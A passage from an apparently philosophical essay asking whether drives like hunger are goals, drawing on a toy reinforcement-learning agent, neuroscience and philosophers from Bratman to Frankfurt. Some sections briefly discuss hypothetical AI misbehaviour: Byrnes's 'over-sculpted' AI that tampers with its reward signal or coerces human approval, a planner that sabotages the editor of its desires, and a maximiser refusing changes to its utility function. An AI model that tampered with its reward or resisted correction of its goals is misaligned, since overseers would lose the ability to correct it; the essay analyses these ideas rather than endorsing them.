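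In a second experiment, boxes held food that escaped unless the agent ate it just after opening the box. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent less for a half-open box than for a closed one. Agents with this reward learned to open boxes while they were still empty, so they already knew how to open them when the food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning then.

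These results show that a built-in reward can differ from the fitness it serves, and can serve it better for that reason. Sorg, Singh and Lewis similarly argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-chosen internal rewards can help a designed agent with limited abilities achieve its designer's goals. In both cases, a drive differs from its purpose. But the view also requires the drive to differ from the agent's goals, and Sorg and colleagues describe the internal rewards as the agent's own goals.

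The hungry and thirsty agents give the view some support on this point. The reward function was the same in every world and contained nothing about corners, so an agent that had learned to walk to the north-east corner for water had acquired a preference that wasn't in its reward function. Singh and colleagues say that the reward captures what all the worlds have in common, while learning captures what is peculiar to one. A Humean would answer that the corner is only a means, and that the agent still goes there to escape thirst. The simulation can't be used to decide between these views, because the agent stores one number for each action and doesn't record what the action is for.

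### Drives that act from moment to moment

People lose interest in food soon after a large meal, without having to relearn each time that they don't want it. If hunger affected what people want only by training them, this change would come slowly, through experience.

The toy agent shows how badly a scoring rule would work if it only trained the planner. Suppose an engineer rebuilds the agent so that the planner no longer uses the scoring rule before acting, but instead keeps an estimate of each plan's value. After each plan, the rule scores the result, and the estimate for that plan moves halfway towards the score. The estimate is already 6 for exploring and 0 for eating. The engineer feeds the agent three times at hunger 6, when a meal scores 12, and the estimate for eating rises to 6, then 9, then 10.5.

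Now the agent's hunger drops to 1, and a meal would score only 2. The estimate is still 10.5, so the agent eats anyway, and the estimate falls to 6.25. That is still more than 6, so it eats again, and the estimate falls to 4.125. It goes exploring only after eating two meals it barely needed. It could avoid this by learning a separate estimate for every level of hunger, but that would take many more meals.

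Byrnes's 2021 essay deals with this in a variation on his model, where the demon edits a set of learned predictions about each plan, such as how likely it is to lead to a lot of eating. The hypothalamus and brainstem then combine these predictions into an overall desirability. They add points to plans that involve eating when the person is hungry and subtract points when she is too full. Byrnes thinks human and animal brains work like this, and part of his evidence comes from experiments on rats short of salt. The original toy agent has the same arrangement, since its rule multiplies the food in each plan by the agent's current hunger.

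So hunger trains a person's desires and also adjusts them immediately. Defenders of the view can accept this and reply that adjusting a desire is not the same as having a goal. Like hunger, cold weather makes the soup more attractive to the woman, and the cold isn't one of her goals. Butlin's claim that hunger changes what an animal finds rewarding would fit this reply well.

The comparison with the weather is partly unfair, because cold weather makes soup attractive only through what the woman wants, whereas hunger, on Byrnes's account, adds points to plans because they lead to eating, whatever else they involve. A mechanism that favours whichever plan leads to food does much of what philosophers meant when they said that a desire for food disposes someone to get it. The view is therefore more plausible as a claim that the bodily state of hunger isn't a goal than as a claim that the built-in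 preference for food isn't one.

*Two notions of a goal* points out that some AI systems stop learning before release, which makes it easy to tell the process that shaped them from the actions they now choose. The distinction is harder to draw in people, who go on learning for as long as they act. The same essay holds that humans learn almost all the outcomes they aim at from feedback, with a few innate exceptions such as suckling. If so, the view implies that a newborn that cries with hunger has the drive but not yet the goal of getting milk, which it will soon acquire by learning that milk is what it needs.

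### How closely learned desires come to match reward

The view depends on a gap between what an agent has learned to want and what its reward function scores. Byrnes argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) that continued learning tends to close this gap. Every error leads to a correction, so the agent's desires match the reward more and more closely. He is writing about a human-like AI that nobody has built yet, but he thinks the same learning process has been running in people all their lives.

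He calls it over-sculpting when a system's desires match its reward function too closely for safety. If human approval is part of the reward function, such a system might kidnap people's families to make them approve. It might also tamper with the reward signal directly. In the extreme case, the system simply maximises its reward function, and there would be little point in denying that reward was its goal.

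Stopping the edits early has its own dangers, which Byrnes calls under-sculpting. The system keeps whatever desires it had when the editing stopped, and these may depend on accidents of its training. They may also concern vague concepts, such as human flourishing, whose meaning could shift unexpectedly as the system learned more about the world. Byrnes does not claim to know how to avoid both dangers.

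The gap can persist for several reasons. Turner observes that the theorems guaranteeing a perfect match assume an agent that keeps trying everything. If they held for people, he says, learning would eventually drive anyone across the world to take cocaine. Experience mattered a lot even in the tiny world of the hunger and thirst simulation, where the agents faced only 144 situations (36 squares with four combinations of hunger and thirst). After 75,000 steps, the agent whose behaviour Singh and colleagues illustrate still acted mostly at random in the rooms it seldom visited.

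An agent may also avoid experiences that would change it. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. He also imagines a man who has campaigned for years to prevent nuclear war and refuses a drug that would make him blissfully content with the world as it is. Some learning may also turn off automatically. Byrnes suggests that the brain revises its compassion mainly when other people are physically present, so people don't unlearn compassion by getting away with harming an absent friend.

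Even so, the gap between the drive and the learned desire is small for hunger. People eat several times a day throughout their lives, and they can't use self-control to avoid the experience of eating when hungry. By Byrnes's own reasoning, the desire for food should match its underlying drive more closely than almost any other desire does. The view is most convincing for rewards that people have never experienced or have chosen to avoid, such as the pleasure of a drug they haven't tried. A hungry adult has learned to want almost the same thing that the drive rewards, so denying that the drive is a goal hardly changes what one would say she wants.

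### The toy agent as a learner

The view best fits the rebuilt toy agent, whose planner relies on learned estimates. At hunger 6, the agent's goal is to eat, which it learned from the scores the rule gave to three meals. Suppose it could also get 5 units of food by fishing but has never tried. The rule would score fishing at 6 × 5 = 30, but the planner's estimate is 0, so the agent never goes. If intrinsic desires are basic goals, the agent is missing an excellent way to get what it wants. But if they only shape its goals, it doesn't want to fish, and would come to want to only if someone took it fishing a few times.

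This view fits the original toy agent poorly, because nothing in that agent learns. Its rule scores every plan before the planner adopts it. If the agent could go fishing, the rule would give that plan 30 points and the agent would set off at once, without ever having fished. Defenders deny that drives are goals on the grounds that drives affect an agent's choices only through what it has learned, and that argument doesn't apply here. They can still say that the hunger level is only a multiplier, but they have no good argument left against counting food and novelty among the agent's goals.

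## The view that the answer depends on the level of description

A fifth view is that hunger involves several systems, and whether food is a goal depends on which system we are describing. Food could be a goal of the brain circuit that promotes feeding without being a goal of the hunger striker whose brain contains it.

A person's organs and her employer might have goals, as well as the person herself. An office worker's kidneys regulate the water in her blood, and her employer is trying to take over a rival company, though nobody has told her. If the kidneys and the company have goals, those goals are not hers, even though the kidneys are part of her and she helps the company whenever she processes an invoice.

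Okasha describes ants infected with a liver fluke, a parasite that has to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. Every evening an infected ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to swallow it. This benefits the fluke, not the ant. Similarly, in one species of fruit fly, some males have an X chromosome that destroys all the sperm carrying a Y, which benefits the chromosome but leaves the fly with far fewer viable sperm. Okasha is discussing what these traits evolved for, so strictly they show only that functions can belong to a part of an organism or to another organism. Anyone who says the same about goals needs a test for which systems have goals.

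The best argument against privileging any level is that every plausible test for having goals seems to apply to more than people. If people have goals because they get back on course after a disturbance, or because we can predict their behavior from their aims, then something smaller or larger than a person might qualify for the same reason. In Daniel Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems of humans and AIs, says he wants a theory of agency that does not treat a "ground truth layer", such as individual humans, as the only real agents.

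### The intentional stance

Writers on this subject most often use a test from Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance applies the laws of physics to it. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that it will do what it was built or evolved to do, as people do when setting an alarm clock. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act sensibly on those beliefs and wants. On Dennett's view, a system has a goal if treating it as having that goal predicts its behaviour well. Okasha explains that this leaves no sharp line between really having a goal and behaving as if one had it.

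The intentional stance works well for a hungry woman. If her fridge is empty, we expect her to go to the shop, and if the shop is shut, we expect her to try a café. Predicting the same things from her nerve signals would take an enormous amount of neuroscience. The stance is less useful for her AgRP neurons. Saying that they want her to eat adds nothing to the simpler statement that they promote feeding when her body is short of energy. The design stance is already enough to predict what they do, so by Dennett's test they are poor candidates for having a goal.

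The hunger striker is harder to classify. Her decision to fast and her desire for food both help us predict her behaviour, so under the intentional stance we attribute both to her, but the stance doesn't determine which of them to call a goal.

### Two agents in one brain

The clearest example of this view is Byrnes's model, in which an editor keeps adjusting a planner's desires to fit the reward. According to *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, the planner is an agent that pursues its desires, while the planner and the editor together form an agent that maximises reward.

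Which description predicts behaviour better depends partly on how far ahead one looks. Suppose a woman's favourite café hires a worse cook. We can predict from her present desires that she will go there today, and from her reward function that she will stop going after a few bad lunches.

The two descriptions can also conflict. Byrnes expects a planner that finds out about the editor to sabotage it by default, because almost any desire is easier to satisfy if it stays the same. An agent that aimed at reward would instead protect the editor. Once the planner had disabled the editor, only the planner's desires would predict what happened next. Even without sabotage, the planner and editor together are an imperfect maximiser, because the editor leaves the planner with desires that are not entirely consistent. So evidence can favour one level over the other, at least for a given system at a given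 time.

It is also unclear which of the two agents is the person. Both are in her skull, and if she is the two together, reward is her goal and soup is a goal of one part of her. But people who would hate to have their love for their children edited away seem to identify with the planner. In that case, reward is the goal of a larger system they are part of. By "desires", Byrnes means actual components of the brain's algorithm, and he says he is not talking about people who merely act as if they had desires, so he does not use the intentional stance to settle the question.

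### Agents composed of agents

Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), is interested in systems where it is useful to take the intentional stance toward at least two layers, such as a corporation and its departments. He calls the whole a superagent and its parts subagents. He sometimes thinks of his own mind this way, with one part that wants to reduce risks from AI and another that wants to drink good tea.

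Game theory describes conflict and cooperation between agents on the same level, such as two people or two countries. Kulveit thinks that researchers need something comparable for the relation between a whole and its parts, and he asks three things of it:

- It should represent wholes and parts by the same type of mathematical object, so that any whole can itself be a part of something larger.
- It should be able to describe real situations, including conflicts between levels and wholes that gain agency at the expense of their parts.
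- Its objects should represent something like beliefs and goals, including goals about other levels. A corporation may want its employees to be more loyal, for example.

He finds existing theories inadequate. Social choice theory, which studies how votes and preferences combine, starts with agents but usually ends with something other than an agent, such as a contract. Models of markets do better, because traders and the market affect each other, but he thinks buying and selling is too limited a way for parts to interact.

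He gives a cult as an example of what a good theory should capture. The members approve of what they are doing, and their preferences match the cult's, so comparing preferences would reveal no problem. Yet they seem to have lost some of their own agency to the group. It is hard to find anything similar with drives. If someone trained herself to feel hungry only at mealtimes, for example, nobody would think she had wronged her hunger.

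The main objection is that the parts of a mind are not much like agents. Filan tells Kulveit that he is not sure he accepts the picture of human psychology as interacting subagents. The circuits behind hunger and thirst affect each other, but calling them agents would be useful only if it predicted something that a description of the circuits did not. Kulveit's own test is whether the intentional stance is useful, so he would have to accept the objection for any part of the mind where it isn't. The objection does not apply to his account of corporations, whose departments contain people who can bargain and make plans.

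### Drives as predictions

Kulveit prefers to start from active inference, a theory from neuroscience according to which the brain constantly predicts its sensory inputs and acts to make some of those predictions come true. A person who predicts that she will be holding a cup of tea can reduce the error in that prediction either by dropping it or by picking up the cup.

In Filan's interview, Kulveit explains drives as predictions that evolution has fixed, such as the one about body temperature, so that evidence never changes them. A person who gets cold can't correct the error by accepting that she is cold, so she has to warm up. She also learns to predict that she will be wearing a jumper when she goes out in cold weather, and this belief "becomes something like a goal". Filan objects that beliefs and desires have opposite directions of fit. Kulveit's fixed predictions partly answer him,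 since a prediction that evidence never changes works much like a command. But the theory then still distinguishes beliefs from desires and only describes them in the same notation.

In 2025 the AI researcher Richard Ngo called for a scale-free theory of agency, one that applies at many levels. He argued that active inference lacks a way to model goals competing strategically inside one agent. In his view, the biggest obstacle to a goal is often another goal, and any goal that can learn from experience will develop ways to avoid or win such conflicts. Whether drives do this is an open question. A hunger striker may think of ingenious excuses for eating, but she could be devising them herself, with her hunger only adding pressure to eat.

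Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a theory that meets the first of Kulveit's demands. They represent every agent, whether whole or part, as a probability distribution over outcomes, and treat the outcomes to which it gives a higher probability as the ones it favours. An agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of that probability. Parts combine by multiplication:

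P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … ÷ Z

Here P(o) is the probability that the whole assigns to outcome o, the weights β add up to 1, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A part benefits from membership if its expected utility is higher under the whole's distribution than under its own distribution.

Suppose that a person has a desire for food and a desire for novelty, with equal weights, and that three outcomes are possible:

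| Outcome | Desire for food | Desire for novelty | Whole person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A meal at home | 19% | 1% | 5% |
| A picnic somewhere new | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| A walk without food | 1% | 19% | 5% |

Each desire has an expected utility of about −0.54 under its own distribution and −0.51 under the whole person's. Both benefit because combining them makes the picnic more likely. Lee and colleagues prove that all the parts can benefit in this way only if there are at least three possible outcomes. If the hunger striker can only eat or fast, her desire for food and her desire to fast cannot both gain from being parts of her. Lee and colleagues also expect that a group can benefit a member without benefiting all her parts. For example, a party might suit a member on the whole but not her desire to sleep.

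However, the mathematics does not show that these parts exist. For any distribution for the whole, one can choose any distribution for the first part and solve for a second that combines with it to give the whole. The same person could be divided into a desire for food and a desire for novelty, or into two parts that correspond to nothing in her brain. Every distribution over outcomes also counts as an agent under the theory, so the theory cannot help decide whether hunger is one.

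### Wholes that disagree with their parts

Even where the parts have definite attitudes, the whole's attitudes can differ from theirs. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have studied a voting problem of this kind, the discursive dilemma. Suppose that an agent's rule is to go out for food if its energy is low and the route is safe, and otherwise to stay at home. Three subsystems vote:

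| | Is energy low? | Is the route safe? | Should the agent go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsystem A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subsystem B | Yes | No | No |
| Subsystem C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every subsystem applies the rule correctly, but the majority's three answers contradict the rule, so the agent has to give up one of those answers. If it votes on energy and safety and then applies the rule, it goes out for food, although two of its three subsystems are against going. If it votes only on whether to go, it stays at home.

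The example supports the claim that a whole can have a goal that most of its parts reject. It also shows that the goal depends on how the parts work together. Anyone who knew both the votes and the procedure could tell what the agent would do, but the votes alone wouldn't be enough. So the whole's goal is a further fact about the system's organisation, and an observer can't change it by looking at the system differently.

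A reader's comment on Kulveit's post describes the opposite case, where the parts can have goals but the whole can't. Two agents each choose heads, tails or a coin flip. The commenter attributes a goal to an agent if some set of beliefs and preferences would make its choice the single best one. Flipping can be the single best choice for each agent, for example if it believes that the other would predict a fixed choice and beat it. But if both flip, the four possible results are equally likely, so the value to the pair is the average of the four. At least one result must be as good as that average, and the pair could have chosen it for certain, so flipping both coins is never the pair's single best choice, whatever its preferences.

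### Unity of purpose

Okasha's condition for treating something as an agent is unity of purpose. For a person, this means that her goals are broadly consistent with each other and her actions tend to further them. Everyone falls short of this sometimes, but if someone falls too far short, we can no longer say what she is trying to do. The hunger striker easily meets the condition, since nearly everything she does supports her fast. But if a woman locked her fridge every evening and broke the lock every night, it would start to seem more accurate to describe her as two agents taking turns.

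In biology, the condition is that an organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its fitness. The ant with the fluke partly fails this condition, because its foraging promotes its survival but its nightly climb reduces it. Okasha also imagines a gene that makes a female mouse kill any pups that lack a copy of it. Such a gene could spread, so the killing would have an evolutionary explanation, but that explanation couldn't refer to what the mouse was trying to achieve, because the killing reduces the number of her surviving offspring.

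Most organisms have evolved mechanisms that suppress conflict among their genes and cells, and Okasha thinks this is why we can usually treat them as agents. This is evidence against the claim that no level is special. He compares the result to the distinction between personal and subpersonal explanation, since traits have functions but only the whole organism wants things. On this account, organisms are privileged because evolution has unified them, and something else could share the privilege if it were similarly unified. A well-run company might be, but a crowd in a shopping centre would not.

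### Whether agency depends on a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue for a more radical kind of dependence. They start from a definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They claim that judging whether a system meets each condition requires first making a choice that the system itself doesn't determine, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

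For the boundary, they use Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we may count as part of the person or part of her surroundings. For goals, they point out that any system with outputs can be described as pursuing something. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. A reward function that gives zero to every outcome is consistent with any behaviour, since it makes every action equally good. We therefore need a further principle to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones, and they mention Dennett's criterion of usefulness as one candidate.

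The argument about boundaries is the less troubling of the two. A question about the woman and a question about the woman with her stick are about different things, and each may have a definite answer. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary may be a special case for this reason. But if goals also depend on a frame, two people could agree that they were talking about the hunger striker, know everything about her brain and behaviour, and still give different answers about whether food was her goal, without either being mistaken.

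*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of someone's perspective rather than of the system. It proposes that genuine agency occurs only in the highest of three classes of information processing. The objection doesn't succeed as it stands, because a property can depend on a frame and still be objective. A seated passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both figures are objective. But physicists can define a frame exactly and convert speeds between frames, while Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames precisely and leave open how to choose a frame.

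*Agency in Physics* (2020) suggests that an agent is the system whose physical connections a description leaves out, which helps explain why the choice of frame can seem arbitrary. Physicists say that someone compresses a gas by pushing a piston, and don't ask what made her push, although wind can compress air just as well. Similarly, it can be true both that a woman chose to eat lunch and that hunger made her eat it. The first description leaves out what her AgRP neurons were doing. The second includes it, which makes her choice look more like something that happened to her.

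### Whether we project goals onto the world

If usefulness decides which systems have goals, perhaps people read goals into nature instead of finding them there, a view Okasha calls projectivism. He gives three reasons to doubt that goal-directed things form a natural kind. First, most biologists seldom use the term "goal-directed", although neuroscientists and psychologists do use it. Second, philosophers apply it to very different processes, and knowing how a salamander regrows a leg doesn't help us understand how a salmon finds its home stream. Third, psychologists have found that from an early age people see purposes where there are none. These processes may have in common only that they remind us of someone trying to do something.

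He does not think this is true of every goal. If human behaviour comes from inner representations, there is good reason to think that the behaviour of some other animals does too. Other cases are illusions. Experiments show that the *Portia* spider follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of vision when it takes long detours to reach its prey, though it appears to study the ground and plan a route. Someone who took the intentional stance would predict many of its movements correctly but misunderstand how it hunts.

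Okasha thinks that if goal-directed processes have something real in common, it is most likely an inner state that represents the endpoint and helps bring it about. Such a state need not be conscious, and could belong to a part of an organism. If he is right, a feeding circuit might have its own goal, but only if it represented getting food. It would not be enough that someone found it convenient to describe the circuit as having a goal.

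### Whether the view answers the question

Someone who holds that the answer depends on the level of description still needs a way to decide whether a person's hunger gives her a goal, because that question is already about one level, the whole person. The other four views disagree about the hunger striker at that level, so a holder of this fifth view has to choose one of them or add a principle such as Dennett's.

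If goals can exist at several levels, a drive can belong to both a person and a part of that person. Recognizing this removes a source of confusion, because philosophers sometimes argue as if showing that a drive belongs to one would show that it doesn't belong to the other. A feeding circuit's goal is usually also the person's at lunchtime, but not during a hunger strike.

The level chosen should also describe a system unified enough to have goals, and treating that system as an agent should predict something that a description of its mechanism does not predict as easily. The choice depends on the reason for asking too. Someone deciding whether to blame the hunger striker for taking a bread roll needs to know about her as a person, while someone developing an appetite suppressant needs to know about her neurons. But the reason for asking only determines which facts to look for, and doesn't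 allow the drug developer to conclude that she has no goals.

### Three levels of the toy agent

The view gives different answers for different systems within the toy agent. The scoring part multiplies and adds, and calling it an agent would not help us predict anything we couldn't predict from its formula. The planner by itself seeks whichever plan has the highest score. If an engineer connected it to a rule that scored plans by their warmth, it would choose warm plans, so food and novelty are not its goals.

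The planner and the scoring part together pursue food and novelty. Describing them this way predicts what they will do at any level of hunger and with plans they have never encountered, such as visiting the market. The larger system of the agent and its surroundings tends to keep hunger at 3 when meals reduce hunger and exploring increases it. If meals stopped reducing hunger, the agent would still value food as before, but its hunger would never return to 3 after a period of starvation.

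So a high score, food and novelty, and a hunger of 3 can all be goals, each of a different system. The hunger of 3 is the most doubtful, because it can be predicted from how hunger rises and falls, without mentioning goals. People who ask about "the agent" normally mean the planner and the scoring part together, and on this view, as on the Humean one, that system's goals are food and novelty. But someone who only wants to know where the agent is heading in the next few minutes can treat eating as its goal and predict its movements equally well.

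## Whether a goal must be open to reconsideration

A hunger striker can end her fast by changing her mind, but she can't end her hunger that way. People who deny that drives are goals often rely on this difference. They say that an agent takes on a goal and could give it up, but does neither with hunger. If they are wrong about what a goal requires, they need another reason to say that food is not one of the striker's goals.

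### Three meanings of "never re-decided"

The claim that nobody re-decides a want could mean that no decision can change it, that it has never in fact changed, or that the question of dropping it never comes up. These can come apart:

| Want | Could a decision end it? | Has it changed? | Does the question of dropping it come up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hunger striker's desire for food | No | It rises and falls | Often |
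| Her intention to fast | Yes | Not so far | At some mealtimes |
| A mother's concern for her child | No | No | Never |
| A sailor's twenty-year-old plan to finish building her boat | Yes | No | Never |

The sailor plainly has a goal, although she has kept it for twenty years without once wondering whether to stop. So we can't deny that a want is a goal just because it has never changed or because nobody has thought of dropping it. Carruthers argues that an intention suppresses its competitors, so if anything, adopting a goal tends to prevent thoughts of dropping it.

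Only the first meaning separates hunger from the sailor's plan, and even that needs a qualification. The striker could reduce her hunger by deciding to eat or to take an appetite suppressant. But she would be changing it indirectly, as she might take a pill for a headache, whereas her intention to fast ends as soon as she decides to end it.

### When people reopen an intention

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman separates cases of reconsideration by how much thought the person gives to whether to reconsider. Often the person gives it none, as when the striker lets a guard carry a tray past her door. Bratman thinks this is reasonable if it comes from habits that serve her well over time, even if reconsidering would have been better on this occasion. She might instead follow a policy, such as reviewing the strike only when her doctor reports or the authorities make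 an offer. Or she might hear that the prison governor has resigned and deliberate about whether the news is a reason to reconsider.

The striker might want such a policy because reconsidering her goal too often could make her lose it. Suppose, for illustration, that she has a 2% chance of giving in each time she reconsiders, independent of the other times. If she reconsiders at three meals a day for thirty days, her chance of lasting the month is 0.98^90, or about 16%. If she reconsiders only at four weekly meetings with her doctor, her chance is about 92%.

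In later work on temptation, Bratman also takes expected regret into account. If the striker expects to be glad afterwards that she held out, she has a reason to stick to her plan even when a meal seems better at the time, but that reason is weaker if she expects to regret the damage to her health.

Under all these rules, some news would make it reasonable for her to reconsider the fast. If the authorities had met every demand and she went on fasting for the same demands, her reasoning would be faulty. Her hunger isn't open to this criticism, because learning that the strike is about to succeed gives her no reason to stop being hungry.

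Intentions do differ from drives in this way. But Bratman was describing intentions, and he allows that people can try to achieve things they don't intend. His account therefore supports requiring goals to be open to reconsideration only if someone can show that all of a person's goals depend on her own choice.

### Setting one's own ends

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, drawing on Kant, defends a similar view in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She says that a self-conscious being can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives her a reason to act. When she wants food, eating becomes her end only if she accepts that desire as a reason to eat.

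Korsgaard's 1997 essay *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* also argues that to have an end is to commit oneself to it, in a way that one can then fail to live up to. If a person's end were simply whatever she wanted most at the time, neglecting the means to it would only show that she had come to want something else more. She could never fail to pursue her own ends, and the advice to take the means to one's ends would be empty.

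The argument fits the hunger striker well. If she grabs a bread roll, she lets herself down, because she was committed to fasting. Refusing the roll would not be a failure of that kind, even though she is hungry.

Yet Korsgaard's account requires that a person be able to accept or refuse what she wants as an end, not that she be able to get rid of the want. Most people accept eating as an end every day, although none of them could stop being hungry by deciding to. On this account, the striker's refusal of food is the reason it is not her end, and the permanence of her hunger is irrelevant.

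Korsgaard thinks a person can stop being a citizen or a member of a profession, but can't stop being a creature that needs reasons to act. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she treats other animals' instincts as playing the role that principles play for people. On this view, a dog's pursuit of its dinner is the dog's own action, even though the dog can't ask whether dinner is worth pursuing. So even on a Kantian view, an agent doesn't have to be able to reconsider its ends, though this ability is part of how people come to have theirs.

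### An agent that would never reconsider

AI researchers' standard example of an agent with a goal is the ideal utility maximiser, which never reconsiders its goal. It has a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, and it always takes the action with the highest expected number. It may change its plans constantly, but it has no reason to change the function.

A reply in *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, a forum discussion that the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2022, explains why a maximiser would resist changes to its goal by comparing it to Gandhi being offered a pill that would turn him into a murderer. Gandhi refuses the pill because he doesn't want people to die and knows he would kill them if he took it. A maximiser likewise judges any new utility function by its current one. The new function would sometimes lead it to make different choices, which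 would be worse by its current standard.

The same reasoning applies to the toy agent if its planner can replace the scoring rule. Suppose that at hunger 6, someone offers it a rule that counts only novelty. The new rule would make it explore, which scores 6 under its present rule, whereas eating scores 12, so it refuses. But a maximiser will not refuse every such offer, contrary to the reply. If the other person added 20 units of food in exchange for the change, the present rule would score the food alone at 6 × 20 = 120, and the agent would accept.

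The maximiser could change its function but never does, whereas a hungry person cannot change her hunger. This difference does not seem to determine whether each has a goal. Suppose an engineer builds two maximisers with the same function and puts them in a world where no replacement function is ever worth accepting. The first can edit its function, while the second has a lock that prevents it from doing so. Neither would ever try, so they make the same choices. It is hard to believe that the lock deprives the second machine of a goal that the first one has.

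This is a good argument that a goal can be fixed, but it does not prove that hunger is a goal. The hunger striker acts against her hunger every day, which a maximiser never does with its utility function, so her desire for food is more like one term in such a function than the whole of it.

### What a person cannot help caring about

Frankfurt's later work treats some fixed concerns as the ones most fully a person's own. In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), he discusses Martin Luther's declaration that he could do no other. Luther was physically able to recant but could not bring himself to do it. Frankfurt calls this volitional necessity. The person cares too much to act otherwise and has no wish to care less.

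Elsewhere Frankfurt describes a mother who concludes after careful thought that she should give up her child for adoption. When the moment comes, she finds that she can't, though she has discovered no flaw in her reasoning and made no new decision. On Frankfurt's view, she has learned something about her own will. Her concern for the child was more deeply hers than her adopted goal of giving the child up, although she never chose that concern and couldn't drop it.

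A hunger striker may be in Luther's position. After several weeks, though she is free to eat the food beside her, she may find that she cannot bring herself to betray the others on strike. Under a rule that goals must be open to being dropped, the fast would then stop counting as one of her goals just when she was most committed to it. This seems to me the clearest reason to reject the rule in its simple form.

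For hunger to meet Frankfurt's standard, the striker would have to care about food, not just be unable to stop wanting it. An unwilling addict can't help his craving either, and Frankfurt regards that craving as a force from outside. The striker may well care about staying alive, which Frankfurt counts in *The Reasons of Love* (2004) among the things people generally can't help caring about. If so, her life remains one of her deepest concerns even while she risks it, and she has a reason to eat that she has neither chosen nor disowned.

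### Fixed constraints as part of the goal

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making in organisations, lists some of the things that models of choice take as given rather than treat as objects of rational calculation. One is the relationship between what a person chooses and how much satisfaction she gets from it. On this picture, every rational choice starts from pay-offs that the person is not deciding at the time.

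In *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964), Simon argued that the goal of an action is the whole set of constraints that the action has to satisfy. Picking out one of them as "the" goal is often arbitrary. Suppose a woman can buy soup with 400 calories for $5, a sandwich with 600 for $7 or a stew with 800 for $10. If she wants the cheapest lunch with at least 600 calories, she buys the sandwich. If she wants the most calories for no more than $8, she also buys the sandwich. Calories are a fixed requirement in the first description and the thing she maximises in the second.

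Simon accepted that some constraints look more like goals than others, because they motivate the person or guide her search for options. Businesses illustrate the contrast. TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of* explains that, in this tradition, firms must make a critical level of profit before giving priority to other goals. By Simon's 1964 definition, that minimum profit is still part of what the firm's actions aim at.

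The hunger striker's actions also have to satisfy several constraints: she must take no food, keep the public's attention, and live long enough for the authorities to respond. If she drinks water and takes salt to last longer, staying alive is part of the goal of her fast. Eating is not part of that goal because her plan rules it out. Her hunger may still affect how she fasts, for example by leading her to ask for a cell further from the kitchen. These conclusions don't depend on which of her wants she could reconsider.

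But the definition is too broad. The woman buying lunch may have an $8 limit only because she has $8 in her pocket, and it would be odd to call staying within it one of her goals. Simon's account needs to distinguish between constraints that come from what a person wants and those that come from her circumstances. A built-in want can then be part of an action's goal as easily as a chosen one.

### Targets that nothing resets

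William T. Powers developed a theory, perceptual control theory, in which fixed targets sit at the top of a hierarchy. Its basic unit is a control loop, which compares something it senses with a target and acts to reduce the difference. A car's cruise control is a simple example:

new speed = old speed + gain × (target − old speed)

If a car starts at 80 kilometres an hour with a target of 100 and a gain of 0.5, its speed rises to 90, then 95, then 97.5. If the driver lowers the target to 60, the same loop slows the car.

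In a living body, other loops do the driver's job. Powers explains that the output of a higher-order system is a target for a lower one, not a muscle force. The brain moves a limb by changing the targets of its spinal reflexes, so the reflexes that hold the limb steady against disturbances don't resist voluntary movement. Similarly, when a woman goes to a café for lunch, a loop for eating sets a target for where she should be, and lower loops set targets for her direction and the position of her legs.

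According to Powers, the highest targets in his hierarchy are inherited, and no loop above them can reset them. A target that other loops keep resetting is therefore a subordinate one. If only resettable targets counted as goals, the position of the woman's left knee would be a goal but the purpose of her trip would not.

The inherited targets also work differently from the rest. *Reorg evolution* (2022) describes how a separate system begins to make random changes to the settings of the control loops when important variables in an organism depart from their reference levels. Powers called this trial-and-error process reorganization, and it stops when the variables return to those levels.

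The theory implies that some high-level loop has set the hunger striker's target for eating to zero. As her body runs short of energy, reorganization should begin to disturb the loops that keep her fasting, which could explain why her resolve weakens. Some hunger strikers have fasted until they died, but the theory can accommodate them too, since random changes may not produce eating in time. It therefore seems compatible with anything a striker might do. *Reorg evolution* acknowledges that this part of the theory lagged behind the rest, and mainstream psychology has not widely accepted perceptual control theory.

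Powers's hierarchy includes too much, since the body's built-in targets include the level of water in the blood, which is not one of the person's own goals. But it does provide a working model in which fixed targets direct flexible ones, so the fact that hunger isn't open to reconsideration is not by itself a reason to deny that food is a goal.

### AI systems that reason about their goals

Among AI researchers, the dispute is about whether advanced systems would have fixed goals at all. In 2022, nostalgebraist asked why so many writers assumed that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have a fixed goal. In the usual picture, an AGI has abilities as broad as a person's and a "wrapper" around them that controls when it uses each skill in pursuit of a single unchanging goal. The wrapper doesn't explain the skills, because wanting to make as many paperclips as possible doesn't give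 a machine any knowledge of how to win at chess.

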